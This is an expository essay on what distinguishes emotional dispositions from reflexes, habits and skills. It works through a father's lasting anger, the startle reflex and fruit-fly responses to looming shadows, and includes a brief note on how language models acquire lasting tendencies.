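# What distinguishes emotional dispositions from habits, reflexes and skills

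## What a disposition is, and four proposed marks of an emotional one

An emotional disposition is a standing emotional state, such as a fear of dogs or a lasting anger at a brother. A person can have one for years, and still has it while asleep or thinking about something else. At times it becomes active in an emotional episode, minutes or hours in which the person feels afraid or angry and acts accordingly. Reflexes, habits and skills are also standing tendencies that stay inactive until something triggers them. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several features that might distinguish emotional dispositions from these other tendencies. The question bears on whether a rat that avoids a shock is afraid, and it has recently come up for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can acquire lasting tendencies in training.

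Four people walk down the same street, past a fence with a dog behind it. A man who fears dogs hears barking and moves to the far edge of the pavement. A postman who likes dogs flinches sideways at the bark, as he does when a car door slams. A woman crosses the road at that house, as she has every morning for years, without thinking about it. A dog trainer steps back and turns side-on, which gives a nervous animal room. All four respond to dogs dependably, and their movements might look much the same for a second or two, but only the first man's tendency is emotional.

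Watching them more closely would not settle what makes it so. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) points out that a skilled action can look and sound the same as one done from sheer habit. When a soldier hits the bull's eye, we find out whether it was luck or marksmanship by looking at his other shots, how he shoots when the wind rises or the target moves, and the advice he gives his neighbour, rather than by looking for a second, hidden event behind the shot. The difference between the four people on the street likewise lies in what else each of them would do, and when.

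### Triggers and manifestations

A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in certain ways in certain circumstances. A glass, to take the stock example, is fragile even if it never breaks. To call it fragile is to say that it would shatter if someone knocked it hard. The knock is the trigger, or "stimulus condition", and the shattering is the manifestation, the event in which the disposition shows itself. Properties of the manifestation do not carry over to the disposition; as Ryle remarks, the habit of talking loudly is not itself loud.

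On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. A glass wrapped in packing material is a problem for this analysis, because it would not break if knocked, yet most people would still call it fragile. One reply, from the philosophers Manley and Wasserman, is that the object needs only to respond in a suitable proportion of the cases in which C holds. This allows the wrapped glass to count as fragile. It also explains comparisons, since the more fragile of two glasses is the one that would break in a larger share of cases. Critics object that nobody has a good way to measure such shares.

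Human dispositions need a similar allowance. *Dormant and active emotional states* (Stout, 2022) describes a person who is frightened by a face at the window but stays outwardly calm. The fear is active, but self-control holds back its manifestation. Someone who is calmly thinking of other things may still be frightened of the neighbour's dog, but that fear is dormant. Ryle held that a man still knows French if he fails to respond to it when drunk or in a panic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*. So a man can fear dogs and sometimes walk past one without showing it.

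Accounts differ on what a fear of dogs is a disposition to do. On the usual view, it is a disposition to have fear. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Alea, who fears dogs in the sense that she tends to experience fear when a dog is nearby. Stout holds instead that the standing state is the fear, and that screaming or running away manifests it. Díaz, in *No reason to focus on emotional episodes*, prefers the phrase "standing fear", arguing that a mere disposition to fear is not yet fear. All of them distinguish a lasting state from passing events, so "emotional disposition" can name the lasting state without taking a side.

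### One track or many

Fragility is a simple model of a disposition, and Ryle thought it could mislead. He called some dispositions single-track because their manifestations are nearly uniform. Brittle things fly into pieces, for example, and a pipe smoker fills, lights and draws on his pipe. Many other dispositions show themselves in varied ways. A gregarious animal has no single movement that shows it is gregarious, and to convey her heroine's pride, Jane Austen had to show what the heroine said, thought, felt and did in a great many situations.

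Another of Ryle's examples comes close to fear. A skater tells everyone that the ice will hold, but he keeps to the edge of the pond, calls his children away from the middle and keeps an eye on the life-belts. He shows his qualms in all of these actions, whatever he tells himself, and no single action is the test of whether he has them.

A disposition is called "multi-track" if it has many different kinds of manifestation. Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, explains the idea with a bank balance. If a customer is in credit, the bank is disposed to honour payments up to a certain sum, to pay out notes from its machines on request, and to do much else that could be described in a very large set of linked if-then conditionals. The balance on the statement expresses the whole set.

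If a disposition is multi-track whenever it has more than one pair of trigger and manifestation, then even fragility may qualify, since a glass can break because someone struck it, twisted it or shook it. At the other extreme, the philosopher Lowe denies that any disposition is multi-track. For a comparison with emotion, the helpful measure is the number of different kinds of manifestation. Fragility has one kind, breaking, while a man's fear of dogs may lead him to run, freeze, plan a longer walk home, or turn down dinner with a friend who keeps an Alsatian.

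### Reflex, habit and skill

A reflex is a fast, fixed response to a type of stimulus. *Understanding Emotions* (2021) describes reflexes as automatic, uncontrollable and narrowly tuned. In the knee-jerk reflex, a tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, and little else about the situation matters. The postman's flinch is also a reflex. A sudden loud noise sets it off, whether or not a dog made the noise.

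"Habit" has a narrow sense and a broad one. In experimental psychology, a habit is a learned response that a cue triggers regardless of the current value of its outcome. *The Aristotelian conception of habit and its contribution to human neuroscience* (2014) traces this usage to the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who contrasted habits with goal-directed actions. In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) call an action goal-directed if it changes both when it stops producing its outcome and when the outcome changes in value. The woman's crossing would be a habit in this sense if she kept doing it after the dog had moved away and roadworks had made the other pavement inconvenient. Philosophers who follow Aristotle use the word more broadly. *The unity and the stability of human behavior* (2014) describes a habit as "a stable disposition for action" that is flexible and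 gives a person more control over what she does. Many skills are habits in this broad sense. From here on, "habit" means the narrow sense unless otherwise noted, because that sense makes habit a clear alternative to emotion.

A skill is a trained capacity to do something well across varying conditions, which its owner can normally use or withhold. This is a working definition, since Yadav and Duque (2023), in *Reflecting on what is "skill" in human motor skill learning*, note that researchers have not agreed on one. Skills and habits both take long practice and run partly by themselves, but *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning* (2025) separates them by adaptability, since a skill is meant to stay adaptable. Ryle similarly held that each performance of a mere habit copies the one before, whereas a skilled performer goes on learning from the last attempt. The dog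 trainer, for example, would stand differently for a puppy and could stay by the fence if someone asked her to.

### The four marks

The first proposed mark of an emotional disposition is that it has an object, meaning that it is about something. The object may be a particular thing or person, a kind of thing such as dogs, or a state of affairs, as when someone is angry that his life has turned out a certain way. An object is more than a trigger. The tap of the hammer triggers the knee-jerk, but the kick is not about the hammer, so this mark would exclude reflexes. Moods are a hard case because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) notes, a person can be depressed about nothing in particular, and philosophers disagree over whether such a state has no object or has the whole world as its object.

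Emotions also seem to respond to the value of their objects. This feature is called evaluative sensitivity. Fear concerns danger and anger concerns a wrong (philosophers call such a value the emotion's formal object). If a fear of dogs had this mark, it would grow when the person saw a large dog off its lead and ease when the owner clipped the lead on. The mark would exclude reflexes, which a type of stimulus triggers whether or not it signals harm, and habits in the narrow sense, which persist when there is no longer anything to gain.

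The third mark is coordination, meaning that several responses occur together. When a hiker meets a grizzly bear on the path, she judges it dangerous, and at about the same time her heart speeds up, her eyes widen, her attention narrows to the bear, she feels dreadful and she is inclined to flee. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, adds that many different things can cause fear (a tiger, a person with a gun, even a hallucination), and that fear can lead to hiding, flight or self-defence. The knee-jerk reflex, by contrast, has one kind of trigger and moves only the leg. Coordination would exclude reflexes and narrow habits, but it is less clear whether it would exclude skills, since Ryle counted knowing how to do something as a disposition that can be exercised in many ways.

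Finally, an emotional disposition shows itself in episodes, which have a start, a course and an end. The man at the fence tenses at the first bark, grows more frightened as the gate rattles, and is still on edge two streets later. This mark would exclude tendencies that come out only in single, scattered responses. The postman's flinch is over almost as soon as the noise is. A belief that the earth is round can show itself in many remarks and inferences over a lifetime, but these do not form an episode.

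None of the four marks refers to conscious feeling, which some theorists regard as the essence of emotion. A dormant fear does not feel like anything, so feeling could at most mark the episodes when the fear is active. Feeling is also very hard to establish in other species. Adolphs defines emotions as functional states, by what they do, and leaves open whether an animal in such a state feels anything.

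The marks are proposals under test. A tendency may have only some of them, and may have each to a greater or lesser degree. Adolphs places the courtship rituals of birds between reflexes and emotions because the behaviour is complex and the state behind it lasts for some time, but specific stimuli trigger the behaviour and it unfolds in much the same way each time. He suspects that where to draw the line may be "more a matter of convention than scientific discovery". Habits have no sharp boundary either. *Bad habits–good goals?* (2024), a review of research on alcoholism, places any given response on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control.

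### Tendencies in language models

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples or signals, such as answers in the style they want. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards some of the model's outputs or actions and the weights shift to make those more likely. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, so every conversation starts from the same ones. Each conversation has its own context, which is the text of the model's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. Context can change a model's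 behaviour a good deal. For example, a long account of some threat may make the model's advice warier for the rest of that conversation, but the wariness is gone in a new one. This is an in-context state. If fine-tuning has made the model wary, the wariness returns in each new conversation because it is stored in the weights. That is a lasting state, and it is the closer counterpart of a fear of dogs that a person has had since childhood.

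## A father's anger at his son: a standing emotional disposition

A son takes his father's car and crashes it into a wall. The father is furious that evening, and weeks later he is still angry with his son, though he is usually thinking about something else. The example comes from the philosopher William Lyons, and Stout adds two scenes to it. In one the father calmly feeds the cat, and in the other something has set him off and he is jumping up and down on his hat. Most people would say he is angry with his son in both scenes. His anger has all four proposed marks, so it can serve as a standard for harder cases.

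### The son and the wrong

The father is angry with his son about the car. In 1963 the philosopher Anthony Kenny distinguished an emotion's particular object, which is whatever the emotion is about, from its formal object, which for anger is a wrong. A person who is angry about something implicitly takes it to be a wrong. Ronald de Sousa later divided particular objects into two kinds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The target is the specific person or thing, here the son. The propositional object is a fact or state of affairs, here that the son took the car and crashed it. The wrong is what the father takes his son's behaviour to have been, rather than a further item alongside the son and the crash.

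Writers describe the formal object of anger in slightly different ways. Aristotle, as reported in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defined anger as a desire, accompanied by pain, to avenge a real or imagined slight to oneself or someone close. Deonna, Tappolet and Teroni, in *Emotion, Philosophical Issues about*, suggest that anger evaluates its object as offensive or obstructive. The difference matters in borderline cases, because if obstruction is enough, a man can be fittingly angry with a wheel nut that will not turn. The son's behaviour would fit either description.

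Things the father is not angry about can set off his anger, such as a garage bill, a neighbour's polite question or a squeal of tyres. They have little in common as stimuli, except that each reminds him of what his son did. Similarly, in an example from Deonna and Teroni's *The Emotions*, Bernard is jealous of Max, but Mary's praise of Max's sense of humour caused the jealousy. The father also doesn't need to have seen the crash. Deonna and Teroni point out that emotions get their particular objects from other mental states, such as perceptions, memories and beliefs, and the father can rely on a phone call from the police and, later, on his memory of the call.

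An emotion is fitting if its particular object has the property that the emotion ascribes to it. The father's anger is fitting if his son wronged him. If a thief took the car and the son was only trying to get it back, the anger is not fitting, even if it is natural. Deonna and Teroni distinguish this standard from two others that are often confused with it: whether the emotion is justified, and whether it is morally acceptable or good for the person who has it. A man who is elated because an unreliable witness told him that his wife has recovered may be right, but he has no good reason for his elation. Amusement at a cruel joke can be fitting because the joke is funny, yet morally unacceptable, and a father's anger can be fitting and still do the family no good.

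An emotion can be fitting without showing evaluative sensitivity, the second proposed mark. A father in a foul mood might shout at whoever came through the door, and if it happened to be his son, his anger might fit by accident. In another of Deonna and Teroni's examples, Michelle apologises to Jonas for getting angry with him and says she was just grumpy, which amounts to admitting that nothing he did was the reason. Lyons's father does show evaluative sensitivity if his anger would fade on hearing that his son had been rushing an injured neighbour to hospital, and deepen on hearing that he had been drinking. Such changes are to be expected if, as Tappolet (2024) holds in *Replies*, the intensity of an emotion varies with the degree of the value it represents. Anger does not always follow judgement this closely, and neither does fear, since people can be afraid of flying while judging it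 safe.

It is less obvious that the anger has an object and a value while it is dormant, as when the father is feeding the cat. Deonna and Teroni think a standing emotional state is about something only because the emotions that manifest it are. Tappolet, by contrast, suggests that a fear of tigers itself implicitly represents tigers as dangerous, even when none are around. This would explain why seeing a particular tiger frightens the person. She offers the idea as an explanatory assumption and does not claim to have proved it. By the same reasoning, the father's dormant anger represents his son as having wronged him. If she is right, the standing anger has the first two marks, as its outbursts do.

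### What the anger leads him to do

Even a short episode of anger, like the hiker's fear of the bear, involves several responses at once. Deonna and colleagues describe someone who overhears a joke at a close friend's expense, stares at the joker with clenched fists and wonders whether to walk away, be rude or hit him.

Over several weeks the father's anger shows in many more ways. He goes over the phone call while shaving and notices dented cars in the street. He remembers the bicycle his son left out in the rain at twelve, but not the summer the boy painted the fence. He is short with his son about the washing-up and complains about him to his sister. His jaw tightens when his son picks up a set of keys. One quiet Tuesday he moves the spare car key to a drawer that locks and works out how much of the repair his son could pay for by Christmas.

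These thoughts, memories, remarks, bodily changes and plans do not resemble one another, and the father could be angry without any particular one of them. They belong together because they all concern what his son did to him. A bad tooth might also give him a tight jaw and a short temper, but it would not lead him to lock up the key. Díaz, in *Against emotions as feelings*, proposes that when people have an emotion, they treat its object as relevant to what they want or care about. The father cares about his car, and probably about whether his son respects him. If he cared about neither, the crash might not make him angry.

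Sometimes the pattern is the only sign a person has that he is angry. Díaz imagines two friends discussing philosophy. One makes a hurtful comment and apologises, and the second accepts the apology and goes on enjoying the conversation. After a while, the first points out that the second has been attacking every claim unusually hard. The second looks for a bad feeling and finds none, but after hearing a list of the things he has said, he admits that he was probably a bit angry. Díaz accepts that some readers will not find the case plausible. If it is convincing, it depends on the whole list, because any one of the objections could have been a normal part of a philosophical discussion.

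Díaz supports this with an experiment by Winkielman and colleagues, who showed 39 students pictures of faces too briefly for them to notice. Students shown happy faces poured and drank more of a beverage than a neutral group, and those shown angry faces poured and drank less, although the groups did not differ in how they said they felt. As evidence that something can affect behaviour without being felt, this is better than an invented case. It is weaker evidence of an emotion like the father's, because only the drinking changed and the students were not evidently angry or happy about anything.

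Deonna and Teroni call a standing anger "single-track" because it is a tendency to have only one emotion, anger. Ryle counted the kinds of manifestation a disposition has, and by that count the father's anger is multi-track. The two usages are compatible to some extent, since one emotion can involve many kinds of response. But if standing anger shows itself only by producing episodes of anger, it is hard to explain why the father locked the drawer on that quiet Tuesday. He may have had a very mild episode as he locked it. He may not have been acting from anger at all, and simply believed that his son could not be trusted with a key. Or standing anger may show itself directly in what a calm person does, which would mean that it is more than a tendency to have episodes.

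### One anger or two

On the usual view, "he is angry with his son" is ambiguous. Pitcher distinguished an occurrent sense, in which the person is feeling the emotion, from a dispositional sense, in which he may not be feeling it now. Lyons applied the distinction to the father, who may be in a rage or may just be liable to get into one. Wollheim separated underlying dispositions from the episodes that manifest them, and Deonna and Teroni keep the word "emotion" for the episodes. On this view, the father's standing anger is a tendency to have episodes of anger when his son is present or comes to mind. This explains why the standing anger does not feel like anything, and why it makes no sense to ask what time of day it took place.

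Stout thinks there is only one anger, which is sometimes dormant and sometimes active. He compares it with botulinum toxin, which is poisonous even while it sits in a bottle. No one thinks "poisonous" is ambiguous between being able to kill people and killing them. Similarly, a fragile glass is disposed to shatter, not to enter a second, active state of fragility. For Stout, the father's anger is a disposition to shout, sulk or jump on his hat, not to become angry all over again. The disposition persists while he acts on it, just as a copper wire remains conductive while it carries a current. If the father lost the disposition at the first jump, he would not go on to the second.

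Stout distinguishes three conditions of such a state, using the example of an engine that can drive a car at 100 miles per hour. With the ignition off, this power is dormant. When the engine is running and the road is clear, the car's movement manifests the power. If the car is up against a brick wall, the engine races and the wheels skid, so the power is active although the car goes nowhere. The father's anger is dormant while he feeds the cat and manifested while he jumps on his hat. At Sunday lunch with his own mother, he may be raging inside while he passes the potatoes, and his anger is then active but held back. Stout holds that the father is in the same emotional state throughout, while the conditions for showing it are met to different degrees.

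This puts Stout at odds with Peter Goldie, who described an emotion such as John's being angry as "complex, episodic, dynamic, and structured". For Goldie, an emotion includes feelings, thoughts, bodily changes and dispositions that come and go over time, so the word "angry" doesn't pick out a single state. Stout replies that Goldie has mistaken the manifestations of anger for parts of it. Someone who knows what xylem does in plants is in a single, stable state, even though explaining it to a friend takes several minutes and goes through stages. This shows that a complicated process can manifest a simple state, but not that anger is as stable as botanical knowledge. Over a month, the father's fury may turn into something closer to disappointment, which looks like a change in the emotion and not only in how he expresses it.

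Wollheim had a different reason for separating the two states. Being in a rage feels like something and having a dormant anger doesn't, so they seem distinct. Stout answers that one state can be felt at some times and not at others. He suggests that people feel their own dispositions by resisting them, much as they feel the weight of a stone by holding it up. This resistance may be automatic, and it may fail. The father at lunch feels his anger in the effort of keeping his voice level. Stout acknowledges that this answer depends on a disputed theory of consciousness. A philosopher who thinks that feelings have an intrinsic quality will still count the rage as a different state.

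Stout's zombie example is harder for the usual view to explain. He is not afraid of a mass attack by brain-eating zombies, but he would be very frightened if one happened, so a tendency to become afraid is not the same as a standing fear. Similarly, suppose the father also has a daughter, who has never touched the car. He would be angry with her if she took it and wrecked it, but he is not angry with her now. A defender of the usual view can reply that the triggers are different, because the daughter would have to do something wrong first, whereas the son only has to come up in conversation. Tappolet's version allows a further reply, because she accepts that emotional dispositions are only partly tendencies to have episodes. If the standing state also contains an implicit evaluation, the father has one of his son and none of his daughter.

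With that amendment, both sides accept a lasting state that is about the son and evaluates what he did, but they disagree about whether this state is itself anger. Díaz agrees with Stout that it is, and he objects to making episodes the main subject of emotion research. He points out that seasickness disposes people to vomit at sea, but no one would study seasickness by concentrating on vomiting. Tappolet replies that both the dispositions and the episodes deserve study, but that one cannot fully understand the dispositions without a clear idea of the episodes they give rise to. Vendrell Ferran (2022), in *Emotions and Sentiments*, argues that an anger that lasts ten years has the same kind of target as a brief one, presents it in the same way and feels much the same when it flares up, so she sees no reason to think that "anger" names two different things. These similarities are real, but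 a defender of the usual view would expect them too, since a tendency to have episodes of anger will naturally share its object with those episodes.

The dispute affects the fourth mark, that an emotional disposition shows itself in episodes. On the usual view, the standing anger produces the episode. On Stout's view, the episode is the standing anger in activity, and the anger produces the shouting and jumping. On this view, the father's rage begins and ends as a current in a wire does. A bounded period of activity can hardly be peculiar to emotion, since a pianist's skill is active for the length of a recital. The course of the episode seems more distinctive. The father flares up when his son reaches for the keys, gets angrier as he hears the excuses, and calms down when his son apologises. These changes follow the good and bad in what the son is doing, so the fourth mark depends a good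 deal on the second. The Sunday lunch adds a practical difficulty, because others at the table may be unable to see an episode that the father holds back.

### Irascibility and fear of dogs

The father was not angry with his son before the crash. When the police rang and he became angry, he manifested another disposition, which Stout calls second-order. A first-order emotional disposition is an emotion, such as anger at the son, that shows itself in things like shouting and brooding. A second-order disposition is a tendency to form emotions, and it shows itself when the person becomes angry, jealous or afraid. The father's second-order disposition is irascibility if he gets angry too easily, but if he gets angry when people deserve it, Aristotle would have counted this kind of tendency as a virtue. Othello is jealous in the second-order sense because he becomes jealous easily. Once he is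 jealous of Desdemona, he also has a first-order disposition, which he has even while asleep.

A person can acquire an emotional disposition and act on it almost at once. Stout compares sudden emotion to closing a switch in a circuit with a battery and a bulb. Closing the switch makes the circuit able to carry a current, and the current flows at the same moment, so the light seems to respond directly to the switch. Similarly, the father can acquire his anger and start shouting before he has put the phone down. The same anger is there the next morning when he has to catch the bus, which is the evidence that he has acquired a lasting state and has not merely reacted.

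According to Stout, some moods are also second-order dispositions. An irritable man, for example, is temporarily disposed to get angry over trifles. In *Moods*, Grzankowski and Textor (2022) also defend the view that moods are dispositions, a view they say has recently fallen into disrepute.

Irascibility differs from anger mainly in having no particular target. An irascible man who has just woken up on a peaceful morning has a tendency to become angry, perhaps in response to slights, but he is not angry with anyone until someone provokes him.

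A fear of dogs is harder to classify. Lyons wrote that he was afraid of Alsatians even at his desk, and that he might be plunged into fear if one suddenly appeared. According to Stout, if this means only that Lyons would become frightened, he has a second-order tendency, and is no more afraid of Alsatians at his desk than Stout is of zombies. A man who plans a longer walk home to avoid dogs when none is in sight seems to have more than that, because his fear already affects what he does. Even this is not conclusive, since he might have noticed that dogs frighten him and be planning to avoid an unpleasant walk.

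### Love and hatred

The father presumably also loves his son. Deonna and Teroni call love and hatred sentiments. By this they mean lasting attachments or aversions to particular people or things, which dispose a person to many different emotions. If Juliette loves Romeo, she will tend to feel affection towards him, pride in his achievements, jealousy of a rival and grief if things go wrong. Someone who hates another person tends to feel glee at that person's misfortunes and indignation when others help them. Character traits such as honesty also involve many emotions, but an honest person is attached to a value, not to a particular person or thing. When the police ring, the father's love may make him afraid that his son is hurt, and then relieved that he is not, before he gets angry.

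Sentiments have the third mark on a larger scale than anger does, because a single attachment ties together whole emotions, not only the responses within one emotion. The father's anger is about the car, but if it became hatred of his son, he might be pleased when his son failed an unrelated exam.

Philosophers disagree about how sentiments relate to emotions. Naar (2013), in *A Dispositional Theory of Love*, argues that love is a disposition rather than a mental event or a pattern in a couple's history, and in *Sentiments* (2017) he maintains that sentiments cannot be reduced to emotions. Vendrell Ferran agrees that the two are different, but denies that the difference is one of time. Some emotions last for years, as Cain's envy of Abel is often said to have done, and a fear may build up slowly over a series of bad encounters. Love and hatred can also be acutely felt. She thinks the difference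 lies in how the person relates to the object. Emotions respond to the value of something, whereas sentiments project values onto it. Hatred makes its target look odious, and people sometimes hate others precisely for being intelligent or beautiful.

If Vendrell Ferran is right, hatred may lack the second mark, since the badness the hater sees comes at least partly from the hatred. In *Subject-Relative Reasons for Love*, Naar argues that being lovable makes love for a person appropriate, just as being fearsome makes fear of a situation appropriate. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a sentiment could be fitting or unfitting and still respond slowly to the facts that would make it so. A father who hated his son might see a selfish motive behind every kindness the boy did him. The anger over the car would be easier to change, and might well disappear if the father learned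 that somebody else had been driving.

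## The startle at a gunshot: a reflex compared with fear

Unlike the father's anger, a startle does not depend on what the person has found out. When someone fires a pistol without warning, the people nearby blink and jerk, and the startle is over before anyone could work out that the pistol held a blank. Madhavan and Srinivasan (2018), in *Analysis of the Startle Response to Flashbang Grenades*, call startle the fastest known generalized motor reaction to unexpected stimuli. "Generalized" means it involves much of the body, unlike the knee-jerk, which involves one limb. A startle can look like sudden fear, and psychologists have disagreed about whether it is an emotion.

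### The blank pistol

For *Is the Startle Reaction an Emotion?*, Ekman, Friesen and Simons (1985) fired a blank pistol and measured in detail how their subjects' facial muscles moved. The subjects knew when the shot would come in one condition but not in another. The researchers also asked them to suppress the startle, and to fake one when there was no shot.

These conditions suit the question because reflexes and emotions usually differ on each one. Someone who knows exactly when a harmless bang is due has little to be afraid of, so fear should mostly disappear, whereas the noise alone is enough to trigger a reflex. A person can often keep an angry face under control, as the father did at Sunday lunch, but cannot stop her knee from kicking just by deciding to. Many people can also simulate a passable angry face, but to simulate a reflex they must reproduce a quick, fixed pattern of movement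 without its usual stimulus.

The measurements supported most of what the psychologists Landis and Hunt had reported about startle in 1939. Ekman and colleagues concluded that startle should be considered a reflex and not an emotion. They related this result to a dispute between the psychologists Zajonc and Lazarus over the role of appraisal, which is the evaluation of what a situation means for the person in it. If every emotion requires an appraisal, startle is unlikely to be one, because a noise alone can produce it.

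But facial measurements alone cannot settle whether startle is an emotion. Someone who thinks the simplest emotions are fast, uniform and involuntary could accept all the data and still count startle as one of those emotions.

### Robinson's case for startle as an emotion

In *Startle*, the philosopher Jenefer Robinson (1995) complains that philosophers have built their theories of emotion on very sophisticated examples. Ryle wrote about an interest in symbolic logic, Lyons about being awestruck by a golden eagle, and Patricia Greenspan about being warily suspicious of an insurance salesman. Startle looks nothing like these, but Robinson argues that it belongs on the spectrum of emotional response and that a useful model of emotion in general can be abstracted from it.

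According to Furtak's *Emotion, the bodily, and the cognitive*, Robinson later applied this model even to people moved by a Tolstoy novel. She holds that their subtle emotions begin with rough "affective appraisals" that do not depend on any cognitive processing. She draws on the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who exposed rats to sudden sounds and concluded that a startle can occur when only pathways below the cortex are active. LeDoux suggests that something similar happens when a hiker jumps back from a snake before her cortex has processed the sight of it. But the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio replies that the hiker could not see a snake at all without her cortex, and Edmund Rolls, another neuroscientist, thinks that recognizing anything more complex than "blobs of light" takes higher-level processing. Even if LeDoux is right that a response can begin before the cortex has processed the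 sight, that early response might not yet be fear.

Furtak replies that even the simplest cases refer to a danger. Someone startled by a fire hydrant that she mistook for an animal responds in a way that makes sense given what she seemed to see. This defends the view that emotions have objects, but it also helps Robinson, since a startle at an apparent animal would then have the first mark. The gunshot is harder for both of them. A spectator at a race may jump at the starting pistol although she can see it and knows what it is. Her startle is caused by the bang but does not seem to be about it.

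The startle also does not seem to depend on whether the noise signals something good or bad. The same noise can make people jump at a wedding or in a war. People jump more easily when they are already nervous, but this shows that fear can strengthen a startle, not that the startle depends on an assessment of danger.

Robinson's position is strongest on coordination. The startle involves many muscles at once and interrupts whatever the person was doing, as fear does. Adolphs agrees that emotions share something with reflexes here, and says they inherited from reflexes both priority over other behaviour and a basic direction towards or away from things. He still leaves startle out of the emotions because it is "not sufficiently differentiated". A startled person does much the same thing every time, whereas a frightened one may hide, run or fight. A response can therefore be coordinated, in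 the sense of having many parts, without being multi-track.

The startle also doesn't develop as an emotional episode does. After the bang, one guest thinks somebody is shooting, grows more frightened and looks for a door. Another sees a champagne cork and laughs. Each may now be having an emotion, but their startles could have been the same.

### A looser link between stimulus and response

The psychologist Klaus Scherer described emotion as a "decoupled reflex". As *The impact of emotion on perception, attention, memory, and decision-making* explains the idea, a reflex inflexibly links a stimulus to a response, while an emotion allows an interval between them. During this interval, the person or animal readies its body and prepares several possible actions while it keeps analysing the situation. Little time is lost, because whichever action proves appropriate is already prepared.

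If this is right, the same stimulus should lead to different actions in different surroundings. The animal's body should also show signs of preparing to act when no action follows, and the response should change as the animal finds out more.

Mouse behaviour fits the first prediction well. Adolphs describes cells in a mouse's midbrain whose signal builds up as a dark shape looms overhead, as a hawk would, or as an alarm call gets louder. Other cells receive this signal, and once it passes a threshold the mouse freezes or runs, depending on how close it is to a hiding place. An octopus may camouflage itself when it anticipates a threat, but it squirts ink and shoots away when the threat is severe and close. In crayfish and squid, by contrast, a very small group of neurons, sometimes a single one, sets off an escape that is rapid, rigid and all-or-none.

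The link between stimulus and response can be loosened by simple means, however. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, a review of fruit fly research, reports that flies are more likely to freeze than to flee from a looming object if they were walking slowly when it appeared. A fly's walking speed may have no bearing on how dangerous the object is. A nearby hiding place does affect the danger to a mouse, so the mouse's choice is somewhat better evidence of evaluative sensitivity. Decoupling stimulus from response distinguishes emotions from the most rigid reflexes, but it does not by itself show that an animal is evaluating anything.

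### Four criteria for animals

Biologists need criteria for emotion that they can apply to animals, such as flies, that cannot report how they feel. *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (Anderson and Adolphs, 2014) treats an emotion as an internal state of the nervous system that causes behaviour and bodily changes. It proposes that such states have four general properties, which it calls "emotion primitives".

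Scalability means that the state comes in degrees. For example, a person can be annoyed, angry or enraged. A change in degree may bring a different type of behavior, as when a prey animal stops freezing and bolts because the predator has come closer. A state has valence if it is positive or negative, which often shows in whether the animal approaches or withdraws. Persistence means that the state outlasts its stimulus. A person's heart rate and stress hormones, for example, can stay high for many minutes after a threat.

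Generalization means that fear has a variety of causes and effects, which the knee-jerk lacks, and that the state can carry over into situations unrelated to its cause. After experimenters shook honeybees vigorously, the bees treated an ambiguous smell more pessimistically, which suggests that the shaking had changed more than their immediate response to it.

Some of these criteria also fit reflexes. To illustrate scalability, Anderson and Adolphs quote Darwin on the starting of a horse, which ranges from a glance at an unexpected object to a violent jump. This is a startle, so if startle is a reflex, at least one reflex comes in degrees. The knee-jerk does too, since a harder tap tends to produce a bigger kick. Adolphs has since written that reflexes are "all or none", which is true of the squid's escape but not of all reflexes. He also grants that reflexes have valence. That leaves persistence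 and generalization as the main criteria for distinguishing emotions from reflexes.

### Flies under a passing shadow

Gibson and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral Responses to a Repetitive Visual Threat Stimulus Express a Persistent State*, tested whether fruit flies meet the criteria. They kept flies in an enclosed arena and repeatedly passed a dark paddle overhead to cast a shadow like a predator's, while software tracked the flies' movements. If the response were only a reflex, a fly should jump or run at each shadow and then go back to what it was doing.

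As the shadows repeated, the flies walked faster and hopped more, and some froze. In a film that accompanies Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?*, a fly jumps, holds still for about five seconds, and then suddenly escapes. Thornquist reports in *can flies feel fear* that the flies kept hopping or running for 10 to 20 seconds after the threat had gone.

In a second part of the experiment, the shadow drove hungry flies off a patch of food where they had gathered. They did not return as soon as the shadow was gone, and by Thornquist's account some stayed away for nearly a minute. The more shadows the researchers had used to disperse them, the longer they took to come back. Gibson and colleagues interpreted the dispersal as evidence of negative valence and of generalization, since the state disrupted feeding as well as walking, and the delay as evidence of a defensive state that slowly decays.

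They could model the results by assuming an internal state that behaves as a "leaky integrator", like a bucket with a hole in it. Each shadow adds water, which drains away between shadows. In the simplest version, the level falls by the same proportion each second, and the fly returns to the food once the level drops below a threshold. If the level starts at S and the threshold is T, the delay is τ × ln(S/T), where τ measures how slowly the bucket drains. For example, if the level halves every 10 seconds and the threshold is 1, a fly that starts at 4 stays away for 20 seconds, and one that starts at 8 stays away for 30. More shadows mean a longer absence, but doubling the level adds only a fixed amount of time.

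Thornquist points out that only a small fraction of the flies hopped, and that stronger stimulation increased their movement only slightly. He finds the persistence more convincing, and thinks it clearly rules out a reflex. A later experiment gives better evidence of generalization than the food patch does. The University of Tokyo's *visual aversion to scary objects* (2023) reports that threatened flies ran away from a visual object that calm flies ignored, so the threat had changed how they responded to something else.

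### Fear or mere arousal

The bucket model also shows the problem with treating these results as evidence of fear. A bucket fills, drains and affects whatever is connected to it without evaluating anything. The flies might simply have been aroused, meaning more active and responsive in general. Strong coffee does this to people. Its effect grows with the dose, lasts for hours and makes them jumpy about all sorts of things, even if they don't see anything as dangerous.

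Anderson and Adolphs themselves provide some support for this objection. Repeated puffs of air make flies walk more for some time afterwards, and the chemical messenger dopamine controls how long this lasts. Anderson and Adolphs also suggest that persistence could be a natural consequence of scalability. A nervous system that adds up stimuli over time has to keep the total, which may remain after the stimuli stop. If so, scaling and persistence in the shadow experiment may be two effects of one simple mechanism, and finding both is less impressive than it sounds.

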